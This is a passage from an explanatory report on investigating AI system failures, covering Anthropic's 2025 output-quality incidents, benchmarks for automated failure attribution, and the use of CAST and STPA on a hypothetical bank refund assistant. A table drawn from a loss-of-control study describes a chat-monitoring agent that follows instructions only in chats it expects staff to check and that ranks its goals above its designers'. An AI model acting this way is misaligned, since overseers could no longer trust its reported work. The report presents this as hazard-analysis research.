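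| Likeliest word lost | Haiku 3.5, and probably Opus 3 and some of Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own platform | From 25 or 26 August; Anthropic undid the change for Haiku on 4 September and for Opus on 12 September |

The routing fault began when some ordinary requests went to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long ones. It affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change to load balancing misrouted many more. The share peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. Users who had reached a wrong server tended to stay on it. About 30 per cent of people who used the programming assistant Claude Code in this period had at least one misrouted message, while others noticed nothing.

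The corrupted output came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The models occasionally produced Thai or Chinese characters in answer to English questions, or made obvious syntax errors in code.

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability, and software then picks from the most likely ones. The lost words date back to December 2024, when Anthropic added a workaround after finding that this software sometimes dropped the most likely token. Engineers later traced the problem to calculations that ran at different levels of precision and so produced different answers about which token was most likely. In late August 2025 they released a rewrite that fixed this, and they removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed.

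But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on which operations ran before or after it and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. As with the index and the prompt, neither the hidden fault nor the removal of the workaround would have caused the harm alone. An investigator who asked only what had changed in August would have found the rewrite and missed the older fault.

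#### Why the evidence misled the search

Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had first released changes to small groups of users. These tests did not detect the problems users were noticing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A model can choose one wrong word and still reach the right final answer, so its score hardly changes. The company concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations.

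User reports reflected real problems but mixed three sets of symptoms, which appeared at different rates on different platforms and looked like random decline. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the load. Privacy rules protected customers by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, but this also made the faults harder to reproduce.

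Sorting the complaints by model, route and date would have made the pattern clearer. Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's own platform may have had all three faults at once between 25 August and 2 September. Haiku 3.5, where Anthropic first observed the lost words, had only that fault. Anthropic's engineers never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 despite a long investigation, but they undid the change there as a precaution. According to *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's status page for the incident, the company added Opus 3 to the list of affected models on 12 September, 18 days after the first of the late-August deployments.

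A customer could not have done this sorting, because it would have seen only its own requests. A bank whose assistant ran on Sonnet 4 might well have spent those weeks rewriting its prompt. The company wrote the published account itself, and outsiders cannot check its percentages.

Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation and added tests for unexpected characters. It also developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run evaluations continuously on the live service, where a routing fault would show up.

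### Automated failure attribution

Researchers have tried to automate part of this work for teams of AI agents. The usual starting point is the Who&When benchmark, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. Three experts spent about 84 hours going through the logs of 184 failures. For each failure, they marked the agent and step responsible for the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Language models identified the correct agent in at most 53.5 per cent of cases and the correct step in at most 14.2 per cent.

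Accuracy has since improved considerably. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked current models to find the error. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, worked back from the final symptom to at most four possible causes, then had a model judge whether fixing each one would have made the task succeed.

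*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps used the results of which earlier ones. In one example, an agent retrieved a correct table of film rankings, but a second agent overlooked the film in tenth place, so the final answer was five instead of six. The map connects the three steps, and comparing the table with the second agent's reading of it reveals the mistake.

| Source | Method | Failures tested | Right agent | Right step |
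|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Best prompting results in 2025 | Whole benchmark | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Claude Opus 5, asked directly | Short logs | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Claude Opus 5, asked directly | Long logs | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Liao and colleagues | Working back from the symptom | Short logs | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Liao and colleagues | Working back from the symptom | Long logs | 74.1% | 32.8% |
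| Deng and colleagues | Map of dependencies | Whole benchmark | 72.3% | 52.7% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the studies used different models and test sets. Judging by the percentages for Opus 5, Zheng and colleagues seem to have tested it on only about 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so a different result on one long log would change the long-log percentage by almost four points.

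Some higher figures come from easier tests. Deng and colleagues found the right step 80.3 per cent of the time on Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark whose makers planted the errors. But the same underlying model, when simply given the whole log, scored 69.7 per cent there and 17.9 per cent on the original benchmark, so planted errors are apparently much easier to find than natural ones.

#### More to see, inside and out

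Better records make it easier to find the cause of a failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failures with complete records, including the instructions and messages that each agent received. Using the full records, their main method identified the responsible agent in 65.9 per cent of cases and the step in 30.3 per cent. Rerunning the system to check suspected causes raised the figure for steps to 33.3 per cent. Without rerunning, and without the inputs and the description of the system, the figures were about 54 per cent for agents and 17 per cent for steps. They also estimate that at least 21 per cent of the original Who&When failures cannot be reliably attributed from outputs alone.

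Examining the internal activity of the model that reads the log may also help. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on this activity in small open models. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, a classifier picked the right step in 47.6 per cent of short logs, while the model's own best answers were right in 14.3 per cent. They conclude that the models' internal activity contains information that is missing from their answers. The comparison is a little unfair, because the classifier had been trained on labelled failures and the model had not. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that internal activity alone barely distinguished the responsible step from the others, and they had to train another program to bring out the difference.

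#### Failures with no single culprit

A more basic problem is that there may be no single right answer. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step that contributed to a failure. They disagreed about the responsible step in up to about 60 per cent of cases, sometimes because they had different ideas of how the agents should have tackled the task. For example, one expert might expect a web search first, while another would accept starting with a program.

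Benchmarks also assign responsibility by different rules. Suppose the refund assistant's language model drops a decimal point and the second model, whose tasks include catching such errors, lets it through. Under the Who&When rule, the language model made the decisive error because its error came first. Chen and colleagues would choose the second model's error, because the system could still have recovered until that check failed. Both labels are reasonable, but they lead to different repairs.

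The standard answer identifies one agent and one step as the cause, so it cannot describe an interaction between components. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers could extend it to several interacting causes. In the worked example, the new index and the new prompt are not steps in a log, because they were in place before the first claim arrived. A tool that identifies the right step half the time can still help the bank's staff decide where to start reading, but it would be a weak basis for deciding who pays.

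### Why control failed, and who should pay

CAST avoids the question of who pays, because its investigators are looking for the reasons why control failed and not for someone to blame.

If the bank, the supplier of the language model and the maker of the index all deny responsibility for a €108,000 loss, a court or insurer still has to decide how much each will bear. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a system for such disputes, designed for factories run by AI-controlled machines. Every agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages that led to them, and the system seals the record so that later tampering can be detected. After an accident, the system discards commands with no chain of effects leading to the harm. It then replays the incident once for each remaining command, leaving that command out, to see whether the harm would still have happened.

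The result is a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1. If two commands were each enough to cause the harm, each gets a half. If both were needed to cause it, each gets a 1, because withdrawing either would have prevented the harm. The degrees therefore distinguish these two cases, for which the Shapley shares were identical. But they need not add up to 1, as Du and Chen point out, so an insurer would need another rule to turn them into shares of a bill.

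Audita reports four findings separately: which duties applied, who breached them, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm followed. It treats someone as culpable only if they breached a registered duty and the breach made a difference. Under that rule, nobody might be culpable for the March refunds, because the bank had never made anyone responsible for keeping old policies out of the search. A CAST investigator would report that missing responsibility as one of the main findings.

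The proposal also relies on conditions that the bank could not fully meet. It requires all influence between agents to pass through the recorded messages, so it cannot account for a decision that managers made in a meeting. Exact replay requires fixed models and settings, so with a model on a supplier's servers, the bank could get only statistical evidence from repeated runs. Du and Chen report good results, but some of these come from a benchmark they built themselves, in which they had set in advance where responsibility lay.

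The bank may need both kinds of inquiry, and it can use the same logs and timeline for both. It should keep the interviews separate, because an employee who expects an answer to affect how much their employer has to pay has a good reason to say less.

### When separate layers are good enough

Investigators can explain many failures without a systems-theoretic analysis. For example, an engineer can replace an overheated server without considering the prompt. Sorting causes by layer is a sound approximation if the interfaces between layers are stable, the investigator can observe what each component receives, and the interactions are small.

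A stable interface keeps the format and meaning of each input the same. If the supplier updates the language model between two tests, the bank cannot tell whether its own change or the supplier's caused a difference in the results. If staff can observe a component's inputs, they can give it exactly what it received on the day of the failure and see whether it fails again. If it works correctly when given the right input, they can look for the fault in earlier components.

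The bank can measure the size of an interaction. Suppose the new index and the new prompt had together produced 2.1 per cent wrong decisions instead of 12. The interaction would be 0.1 percentage points. Each change would add 0.5 points alone, have a Shapley share of 0.55, and remove 0.6 if undone. These three figures are so close that it hardly matters which one the bank uses, and the teams responsible for the index and the prompt can work separately. In the original example the figures were 0.5, 5.5 and 10.5, and neither team could have explained the failure from its own tests.

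The average interaction can be small even when the interaction is large in a few cases. If the two changes interact only on foreign-currency fees, which make up 2 per cent of claims, an interaction of 40 points on those claims would add 0.8 points to the overall rate. The bank should therefore repeat the calculation for each type of claim, and again whenever the supplier changes the model.

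## Turning findings into changes and looking for the next accident

Suppose the bank's investigators finish in May. They can explain the 9,000 refunds, but the assistant could still make the same mistake with another fee. One of their main findings is that nobody was responsible for keeping old policies out of the search. To act on it, the bank needs a constraint the system must meet, a person responsible for it, a change that enforces it, and a measure that would show if the change had not worked.

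### Weak and strong recommendations

Retraining the model or reminding staff to keep the store up to date would not have helped much here, though both are tempting recommendations after an AI failure. A retrained model would probably have followed the same old passage, and a reminder would not have removed the bank's need to answer complaints about February.

Reminders also lose their effect over time. O'Reilly's *Making Recommendations*, a chapter from a field guide for accident investigators, observes that people are more careful only until the novelty of the accident fades. A new procedure eventually conflicts with the demands of the job or gets lost among other paperwork. A working paper for a meeting of ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, calls a recommendation to follow procedures useless because it states the obvious.

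In a doctoral thesis on healthcare investigations, Lea reviewed earlier research and found that recommendations tended to target individuals' behaviour rather than weaknesses in the system. Lea also found little agreement on how to judge whether a recommendation was effective.

A rough test of a recommendation is whether it would change anything on the control structure diagram. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, lists the possible changes: adding or removing a controller, a control action or a source of feedback, and changing a controller's responsibilities, the conditions under which it must act, or what its process model includes.

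| Weak recommendation | Stronger recommendation | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | Make the search return only the policy in force on the date of the charge, taking that date from the account record | The language model's process model |
| Remind staff to keep the store up to date | Make the store refuse a new policy until staff enter the date on which the old one ends | The control over what staff add to the store |
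| Tell managers to read the nightly report carefully | Check a weekly sample of refunds against the policy in force | The feedback that managers receive |

A recommendation can pass this test and still be poor. For example, adding an approval by someone who has no time to read the claims would change the diagram. Retraining can also be a sound remedy if someone specifies the behaviour they want and tests for it afterwards.

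### From a finding to a measure

The bank could record its main finding like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Constraint | The assistant approves a refund only under the policy in force on the date of the charge |
| Owner | The head of customer policies |
| Change | End dates in the store, and a search that selects policies by date |
| Measure of the work done | All policies in the store have correct dates by 1 June |
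| Measure of the result | No refund in the weekly sample breaks the policy in force |

The owner should be one person with the authority to act. *From analysis to action*, guidance from the Betsy Lehman Center, a patient safety agency in Massachusetts, advises against giving the job to a committee because that dilutes accountability. It also recommends measuring both whether the work was done and what resulted, and stating in advance how and when to measure each and what level to expect. The bank needs both measures because staff could enter every date on time while the search still ignored them.

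The size of the sample determines what a clean result means. If a share p of all refunds is wrong, a random sample of n refunds includes at least one wrong refund with this probability:

- chance of finding a wrong refund = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the March errors made up 2 per cent of all refunds, a random sample of 150 would have had a 95 per cent chance of including one. But every refund of the foreign-currency fee was wrong, so checking one refund of each type of fee would have been certain to find the problem. If an error affects one refund in a thousand and is unrelated to the type of fee, the bank would need a random sample of about 3,000 to have the same 95 per cent chance, so an automatic check would be more practical.

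Somebody other than the owner of a change should decide whether it has worked. Palyok (2024) describes how American Airlines splits these roles: business departments own the recommendations from CAST, and safety engineers track their status. The airline then monitors the effects through sources such as flight data and staff reports. Palyok's slides also list reactions that an investigator has to manage. One of these, "The employee still didn't follow procedures", could easily turn a good recommendation back into a reminder to follow procedures.

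An organisation's promise to act on a recommendation also doesn't show that the action succeeded. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch assesses how organisations respond to its recommendations. Its *What is a safety recommendation* explains that an "Adequate" response does not mean the organisation has completed the work or solved the problem.

### Using STPA on the refund assistant

These repairs should stop the bank from paying refunds under old policies, but its next loss may have a different cause. STPA is a way to look for that cause in advance. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and build loss scenarios.

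#### Step 1: define the purpose

The analyst lists the losses that stakeholders want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. A short version for the bank has two of each:

- Loss 1: the bank pays money it does not owe.
- Loss 2: a customer does not receive money the bank owes.
- Hazard 1: the refund service approves more money than the bank owes on a charge (loss 1).
- Hazard 2: the refund service leaves a valid claim unpaid (loss 2).

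Hazard 1 is broader than the hazard in the March investigation, which was that the assistant worked from a policy no longer in force. The handbook warns against including a cause in a hazard, because the team may then overlook other causes. It also advises against the word "unsafe", since the hazard is supposed to define what unsafe means.

The analyst turns a hazard into a constraint by reversing it. For hazard 1, the constraint is that the refund service must never approve more than the bank owes on a charge. The analyst can add a second constraint in case the first is violated, for example that the bank must detect an excessive refund within a day and stop similar payments.

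#### Step 2: model the control structure

The bank can start with the diagram from its CAST investigation, but it needs to add the route by which complaints staff pay refunds by hand. The investigators left this route out because it had no bearing on the March failure. The assistant and the complaints staff are two controllers acting on the same accounts, and neither receives direct notice of the other's payments. The handbook notes that controllers working in parallel can act quickly but may make wrong assumptions about what the others are doing.

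#### Step 3: identify unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action has five parts: the controller, the type of error, the control action, the context that makes it unsafe, and the hazard it can lead to. For "issue refund", the bank might write:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The assistant does not issue a refund when the bank owes one | 2 |
| Given wrongly | The assistant issues a refund when staff have already refunded the charge | 1 |
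| Wrong time or order | The assistant issues a refund before the fee has reached the customer's account, and the shop may still cancel the payment | 1 |
| Wrong duration | Does not apply, because a refund is a single event | None |

Duration matters only for control actions that continue over time, such as the managers' permission for automatic refunds. This permission would be unsafe if managers left it on after a fee policy changed but before anyone had tested the assistant on the new policy.

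The context has to describe the actual conditions, not what the controller believes. "When staff have already refunded the charge" is a correct context. "When the assistant wrongly believes the charge is outstanding" is a possible cause, which belongs in the next step. The analyst also has to include actions that an existing safeguard might catch, because STPA considers the worst case, in which the safeguard fails.

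#### Step 4: build loss scenarios

A loss scenario explains why an unsafe control action might happen, or why a correct one might not have its intended effect. Thomas sorts scenarios into four classes according to where the control loop goes wrong:

| What goes wrong | Example at the bank |
|---|---|
| The controller has correct information but makes an unsafe decision | The language model receives the current policy and follows an old one that came with it |
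| The controller receives wrong, late or missing information | The account record does not yet show a refund that staff paid |
| The control action does not arrive properly | A request for a valid refund never reaches the payment tool |
| The controlled process does not respond properly | The payment tool receives the right amount but pays the wrong account |

The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 shows why an analyst should check even a controller that seems to have the right information. According to Thomas, the lander's legs vibrated as they unfolded during the descent, and the sensors in its feet briefly signalled a landing. Although the sensors and the computer worked as specified, the computer treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the lander was still in the air.

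Thomas imagines a case in which the touchdown signal correctly shows that the lander is still in the air, and asks what would stop the computer from shutting down the engines anyway. One answer is a rule that the software must not shut them down without an active landing signal. The real software had no such rule, and its safety assessment, which looked for component failures, missed the omission.

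In the bank's scenario, a customer phones on Monday morning about a €12 fee that the bank charged by mistake, and a member of staff refunds it by hand. The account record that the assistant reads is updated only at night. The customer checks the app that afternoon, sees no refund and asks for one there. The assistant's process model still shows the fee as outstanding, so the assistant approves a second €12 refund.

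None of the existing barriers would stop this payment. The draft is consistent with the policy, the amount is below €200, and by the end of the night both payments have matching entries. Numbering claims and rejecting repeats would not help either, because the phone call and the app request are separate claims.

The constraint therefore has to apply to the charge. The payment tool must reject any refund that would bring the total refunded on a charge above the original fee, and it must add staff refunds to that total as soon as they are paid. The payments manager could be responsible for this constraint.

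The bank could monitor how often the tool rejects a second refund. Each rejection is a near miss, because the assistant proposed a payment that the bank did not owe. Managers could treat a rising count as a warning that account records were out of date more often, even though the bank had lost no money. A count of zero could also mean that the check had stopped working, so staff should regularly submit a duplicate refund in a test account.

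### Applications of STPA to AI

The refund assistant is an invented example, but researchers have tried STPA on several kinds of AI system. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) examined how much the method would have to change. The lead author applied it to three systems: a statistical model that warns doctors of infection in premature babies, a learning program that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The analysis covered three parts of each system's development or use and produced nine control diagrams.

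They found that the main steps carried over with few changes. Unsafe control actions came from malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and bad communication between teams. Missing feedback between teams was a common cause. For example, model developers often used data that another group had collected earlier, and had no established way to report problems to that group.

The infection warning also showed that the same output can have different roles in a control structure. If doctors are free to ignore the warning, it is feedback, but if the hospital requires them to follow it, the system controls the doctors. Similarly, if the bank's managers told complaints staff to accept whatever the assistant decided, the assistant would control the staff.

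Rismani and colleagues turned their experience into a guideline called PHASE, for people without training in system safety. Four people tried an early draft, and their comments made the wording clearer. This trial is not enough to show that a newcomer using PHASE would find the important hazards.

#### AI-specific causes for each part of the loop

An analyst who knows STPA but not AI may have trouble thinking of causes in step 4. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides a table of prompts that links each part of a control loop to characteristics of AI. The paper applies the table to a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to monitor chats and flag possible bomb threats.

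| Part of the loop | AI-specific cause | In the chat-monitoring example |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's decisions | People depend on the AI too much to intervene | Staff do not correct the agent although it flags the wrong conversations |
| The controller's process model | People misjudge what the AI can do or how its performance has changed | Staff do not know that the agent misses a new form of coded language |
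| The process containing the AI | The AI ranks its goals differently from its designers | The agent puts privacy first and does not flag chats that would identify someone |
| The route for control actions | Changes take effect too slowly | Threats go unnoticed while new monitoring settings await approval |
| The route for feedback | The AI gives a misleading picture of its work | The agent follows instructions only in the chats it expects staff to check |

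Barrett and colleagues found the table straightforward to use, and many of its rows fitted the example. But they had written both the table and the example, and they did not compare the results with those of an ordinary STPA. The trial shows that the prompts can produce plausible scenarios, but it does not show that an analyst would miss those scenarios without them.

They also limit their claims to one simple control loop, in which people supervise a system containing an AI while it runs. They leave out systems with several interacting agents, AI that modifies itself or its own training, systems without a single controller, and controllers that combine people and AI. The bank could therefore use the table to analyze its managers' supervision of the assistant, but it would need other prompts for the language model's control of payments and for the second model's checks.

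#### From a hazard to a rule on tool calls

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to language-model agents that use tools. Its example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. Listing events and sending emails are both normal parts of the agent's job, and the harm comes from combining them.

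The analysis starts with what people value. The user values privacy and colleagues value timely news, so the losses include disclosing private information and giving late notice. To prevent these losses, emails must leave out private details unless the user allows them, and the agent must promptly tell everyone invited when an event changes.

Doshi and colleagues then turn the requirements into rules that a program outside the agent could enforce. Some rules forbid a sequence of tool calls or a flow of data, and others require one. The remaining rules let an action proceed or require the user to confirm it. A simple rule that blocked all emails after the agent had read the calendar would protect privacy, but it would probably also stop the agent from telling anyone about the new time, so designers have to consider the two requirements together.

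Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in a formal model, a logical description of the agent and its tools that a program can search for violations. The program quickly found ways for private data to leak without the rules, but it found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and send emails. The search covered only sequences up to a fixed length, and they had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a real agent. The rules also depend on correct labels. If the calendar labels the medical appointment as public, a rule about private data will not block it.

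This approach suits constraints that a program can check from reliable records. The bank can enforce "total refunds on a charge may not exceed the fee" this way because it has both figures. A constraint that replies must not mislead customers would be much harder to express as a rule on tool calls.

#### Analysing the analysis tool

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used STPA and two related methods to study AI agents inside a company that develops them. With STPA, they found that a correct decision to intervene can come too late because approval is slow or a warning is delayed. They worked from public documents and could not confirm that these problems occur in practice.

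Carlucci and colleagues had a language model suggest loss scenarios, and they caution that this may have influenced which scenarios they considered. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) addresses this problem by applying STPA to an AI-assisted tool that performs STPA. The controllers in that analysis include the language model, the checks on its output, and the engineer on call. If the bank used such a tool, a sensible constraint would be to record the model version and instructions behind every result, so that staff could tell whether a hazard had disappeared because of a repair or a change of model.

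### Reusing the analysis when the system changes

An STPA describes the system at one point in time and rests on assumptions that may later become false. The handbook illustrates this with the 2002 collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS, an onboard system, warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them how to avoid it. Its designers assumed that if TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting instructions, pilots would follow TCAS and airlines would train them to do so. The control centre was also supposed to have two controllers on duty.

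For some time before the collision, the centre had not followed the staffing rule at night. The assumption about training had long been false at the airline involved. Checking either assumption could have shown, before anyone was hurt, that the control structure was deteriorating.

The handbook therefore recommends recording four things for each important assumption: what it is, how to check it, when to check it, and what to do if it is false. It calls the changes that should prompt a check "signposts". When one occurs, the bank can save work by returning to the earliest STPA step whose results may have changed.

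| Signpost | Assumption in doubt | Return to |
|---|---|---|
| The bank wants to use the assistant for loans | The analysis covers all the losses that matter | Step 1 |
| The assistant gets a tool that can close accounts | The diagram shows everything the assistant can do | Step 2 |
| A fee policy changes | The analysis lists the situations in which a refund would be wrong | Step 3 |
| The supplier updates the language model | The second model still catches most of its errors | Step 4 |
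| Claims double but the number of staff does not | Somebody reads every report in time | Step 4 |

A bank that repeated its analysis only after software updates would have missed the policy change on 1 March. A change of model can be just as easy to miss, because the diagram looks the same. Carlucci and colleagues point out that the safeguards around a new model may still be set up for the old one.

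Some changes are too gradual to serve as a signpost. Carlucci and colleagues describe how exceptions to permissions can accumulate, people remove alarms that have never detected a problem, and reviewers get more work without more time. The same kind of slow drift occurred at Bhopal, and Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits to detect it. Twice a year, for example, someone at the bank could follow a few claims from start to finish and compare what happens to them with the diagram.

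The bank should also do a new analysis after any incident or near miss, and that analysis should cover the monitoring. If no indicator gave a warning, the bank should find out whether it had overlooked an assumption or failed to check one.

The bank should decide on its response before an assumption fails. According to the handbook, people tend to explain away warnings that conflict with their other goals, and it may be better to make someone outside the project responsible for acting on them. The bank could decide now that if the weekly sample contains even one refund under an outdated policy, the payment tool will stop automatic refunds of that fee. Staff would pay valid claims by hand until the head of customer policies had found the cause and someone else had tested the repair.

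## Judging an analysis: evidence and objections

The bank now has a CAST report, a bow-tie diagram and an STPA, and its board may ask whether a cheaper method would have led to the same repairs. Ideally, several teams would analyze the same system with different methods, and the comparison would cover how many real causes each team found, how many it missed and how long it took. This is hard to arrange because nobody has a complete list of the real causes to check the findings against. Most of the evidence therefore comes from people who applied the methods themselves and then judged the results.

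### Eight methods and one collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted its own driving system to the car, a Volvo, and a test operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

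Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, analysed the collision with eight methods in order to recommend one for a possible British body that would investigate road accidents. They used CAST, bow-ties, fault trees and five others:

- AcciMap, which Rasmussen devised, places decisions and events on levels that run from the street up to government, and links them with arrows.
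- HFACS sorts human and organisational failures into fixed categories based on the Swiss cheese model.
- FRAM describes the functions a system performs and looks for ordinary variations that become dangerous in combination.
- EAST-BL maps the networks of tasks, information and people in a system and looks for breaks in them.
- STEP sets out what each person or machine did along a timeline.

They checked how many of six system levels, from equipment up to government, each method covers. They also checked each method against seven principles that Rasmussen set out in 1997, including that accidents have many contributing causes and that systems drift towards danger.

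| Method | Levels covered, out of 6 | Principles covered, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 6 | 6 |
| CAST | 6 | 5 |
| EAST-BL | 5 | 5 |
| Fault tree | 4 | 5 |
| HFACS | 4 | 5 |
| STEP | 4 | 5 |
| FRAM | 4 | 3 |
| Bow-tie | 3 | 4 |

Stanton and colleagues recommended AcciMap because it scored best for practicality and tied with fault trees for first place in methodological quality. The weaknesses they listed for CAST include the time and knowledge needed to draw the control structure.

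AcciMap had an advantage because both scales in the table come from the same work by Rasmussen as AcciMap itself. Stanton and colleagues acknowledge this for the seven principles. They also gave the practical scores themselves after carrying out the analyses, and the RAC Foundation's *Models and methods for collision analysis* (2019), which reports the same comparison, describes its basis as expert judgement. A method that "covers" a level prompts the analyst to look there, but the analyst's findings may still be wrong.

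Stanton and colleagues had only a short preliminary report and news articles to work from. They took the road to be unlit, but street lighting did illuminate it, according to the official findings quoted in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2026). Because of this mistake, they listed the unlit street as a threat on their bow-tie diagram and included better lighting among their possible recommendations. None of the eight methods would have corrected the mistake.

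The top event in their bow-tie, the failure to detect the pedestrian, is also doubtful, because the car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Its designers had left emergency braking to the operator, who was looking down towards where she had put her phone.

The AcciMap shows 39 decisions, actions and events involving 19 actors, and led to 21 possible recommendations. The official investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's risk assessment, its oversight of operators and its safety culture, as well as Arizona's oversight of testing. They found these faults in the company and the state without publishing an AcciMap, although Appicharla thinks their recommendations implicitly followed Rasmussen's framework. Access to Uber's records probably mattered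 at least as much as the choice of diagram.

### The misnamed cities

*The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2026) offers a closer comparison from Google, between a CAST analysis and an ordinary root-cause analysis of the same fault. Google Maps had imported a US census dataset in which some cities had official names such as "Indianapolis city (balance)". Specialists evaluated the dataset and passed it, and users then noticed the word "balance" next to city names.

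| Stage | Root-cause analysis | CAST |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication | The evaluation tool could not detect wrong names, and the import policy did not specify which states to check | The team responsible for the policy believed it would catch any problem, because earlier datasets had been uniform and this was the first census import with city information |
| After users complained | No root cause at this stage | Engineers took a long time to withdraw the dataset, because they did not know the scale of the problem and responsibility was split between two teams |

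CAST's clearest addition to the ordinary analysis is its account of the slow withdrawal. Both root causes in the ordinary analysis occurred before publication, so if a team fixed only those, withdrawal might be just as slow next time.

The ordinary analysis still produced good remedies. The specialists appear to have checked four states and found nothing wrong, while six other states contained misnamed cities. Even if they had picked the four states at random, they would have had a 59 per cent chance of missing all six:

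- 44/50 × 43/49 × 42/48 × 41/47 ≈ 0.59

They would have had to check 19 states to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the six. Automatically checking every name for odd characters such as brackets is much better, and this check was on the ordinary analysis's list of actions.

Barroso's summary describes root-cause analysis as "technical only", which seems a little unfair, since the root-cause analysis in this case criticised the import policy and proposed a new team of reviewers. The CAST analysis also began with the first set of findings already available, so anyone who took another careful look might have found some of what it added.

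### Outages that did not happen

Google has also published an account of its use of STPA. It reports that each analysis took "engineer-weeks" and that together the analyses found hundreds of scenarios, which its engineers could deal with before any of them caused an outage.

Its main example is a program that reduces a service's quota of computing resources when the service consistently uses less than it has. In 2021 this program received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, and it calculated a quota well below what the service needed. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could stop it, but nobody received notice, and the cut eventually took effect and caused a significant outage. Engineers had given a lot of attention to how the program adjusted quotas and much less to how it got its usage figures. STPA requires an analyst to examine both.

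This account is excellent as an explanation of the method but weaker as evidence that STPA predicts outages, because it does not establish that anyone had identified the scenario before it happened. Google adds that it has since anticipated similar problems in many other systems, and Klein (2025), in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, claims that the method has prevented major incidents and saved months of rework. Prevented incidents are very hard to count, because once engineers have repaired a fault, nobody finds out whether it would have caused an outage.

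A company could get better evidence by keeping dated copies of its analyses. Whenever a system later failed, staff would check whether the analysis had included that scenario and whether any other method they had used had included it, since misses would be as informative as hits.

For AI agents, the closest thing to a comparison of methods is a study by Carlucci and colleagues, who applied STPA, FRAM and STECA to the same coding agent. STECA applies the ideas of STAMP to an early description of a system, before a detailed design exists. They found late interventions, slow erosion of safeguards, and some responsibilities and feedback loops that outsiders cannot verify from the companies' published frameworks. The findings complement one another, which is a reason to use more than one method on an important system. They argue that testing the model alone may miss such risks, but one generic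 scenario cannot show how often this happens.

### Would another analyst find the same causes?

If two competent teams analyse the same failure and name different causes, the bank's repairs depend on which team it hired. A method is reliable if different analysts, or the same analyst on another day, reach the same result, and valid if it detects the underlying causes. Stanton and colleagues call reliability and validity arguably the most important criteria, but they found little information about either for most of the eight methods. Fixed categories like those in HFACS should make analysts more consistent but also steer them towards the kinds of failure on the list.

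The bank can measure agreement on its own system. Suppose two teams carry out an STPA separately. One finds 40 loss scenarios, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. Together they have found 50 different scenarios, of which they agree on only 40 per cent. Ecologists use the same kind of count to estimate how many animals live in a forest:

- estimated total = (first list × second list) ÷ scenarios on both = (40 × 30) ÷ 20 = 60

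So about 10 scenarios are probably missing from both lists. This estimate assumes that the teams found their scenarios independently, and they probably didn't. If both attended the same training course and tend to overlook the same things, their lists will overlap more than they would by chance, and the true number missing will be higher. The bank's two models had the same problem.

Comparing analyses also requires a rule for when two scenarios count as the same. The software in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* compares analyses written by different language models, and an early version reported total disagreement because the models had used different names for the same controllers. Agreement was 43 to 61 percentage points higher when entries were compared by meaning rather than by shared words. The bank's teams should agree on their matching rule before they see each other's lists.

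### Hindsight, stopping points and boundaries

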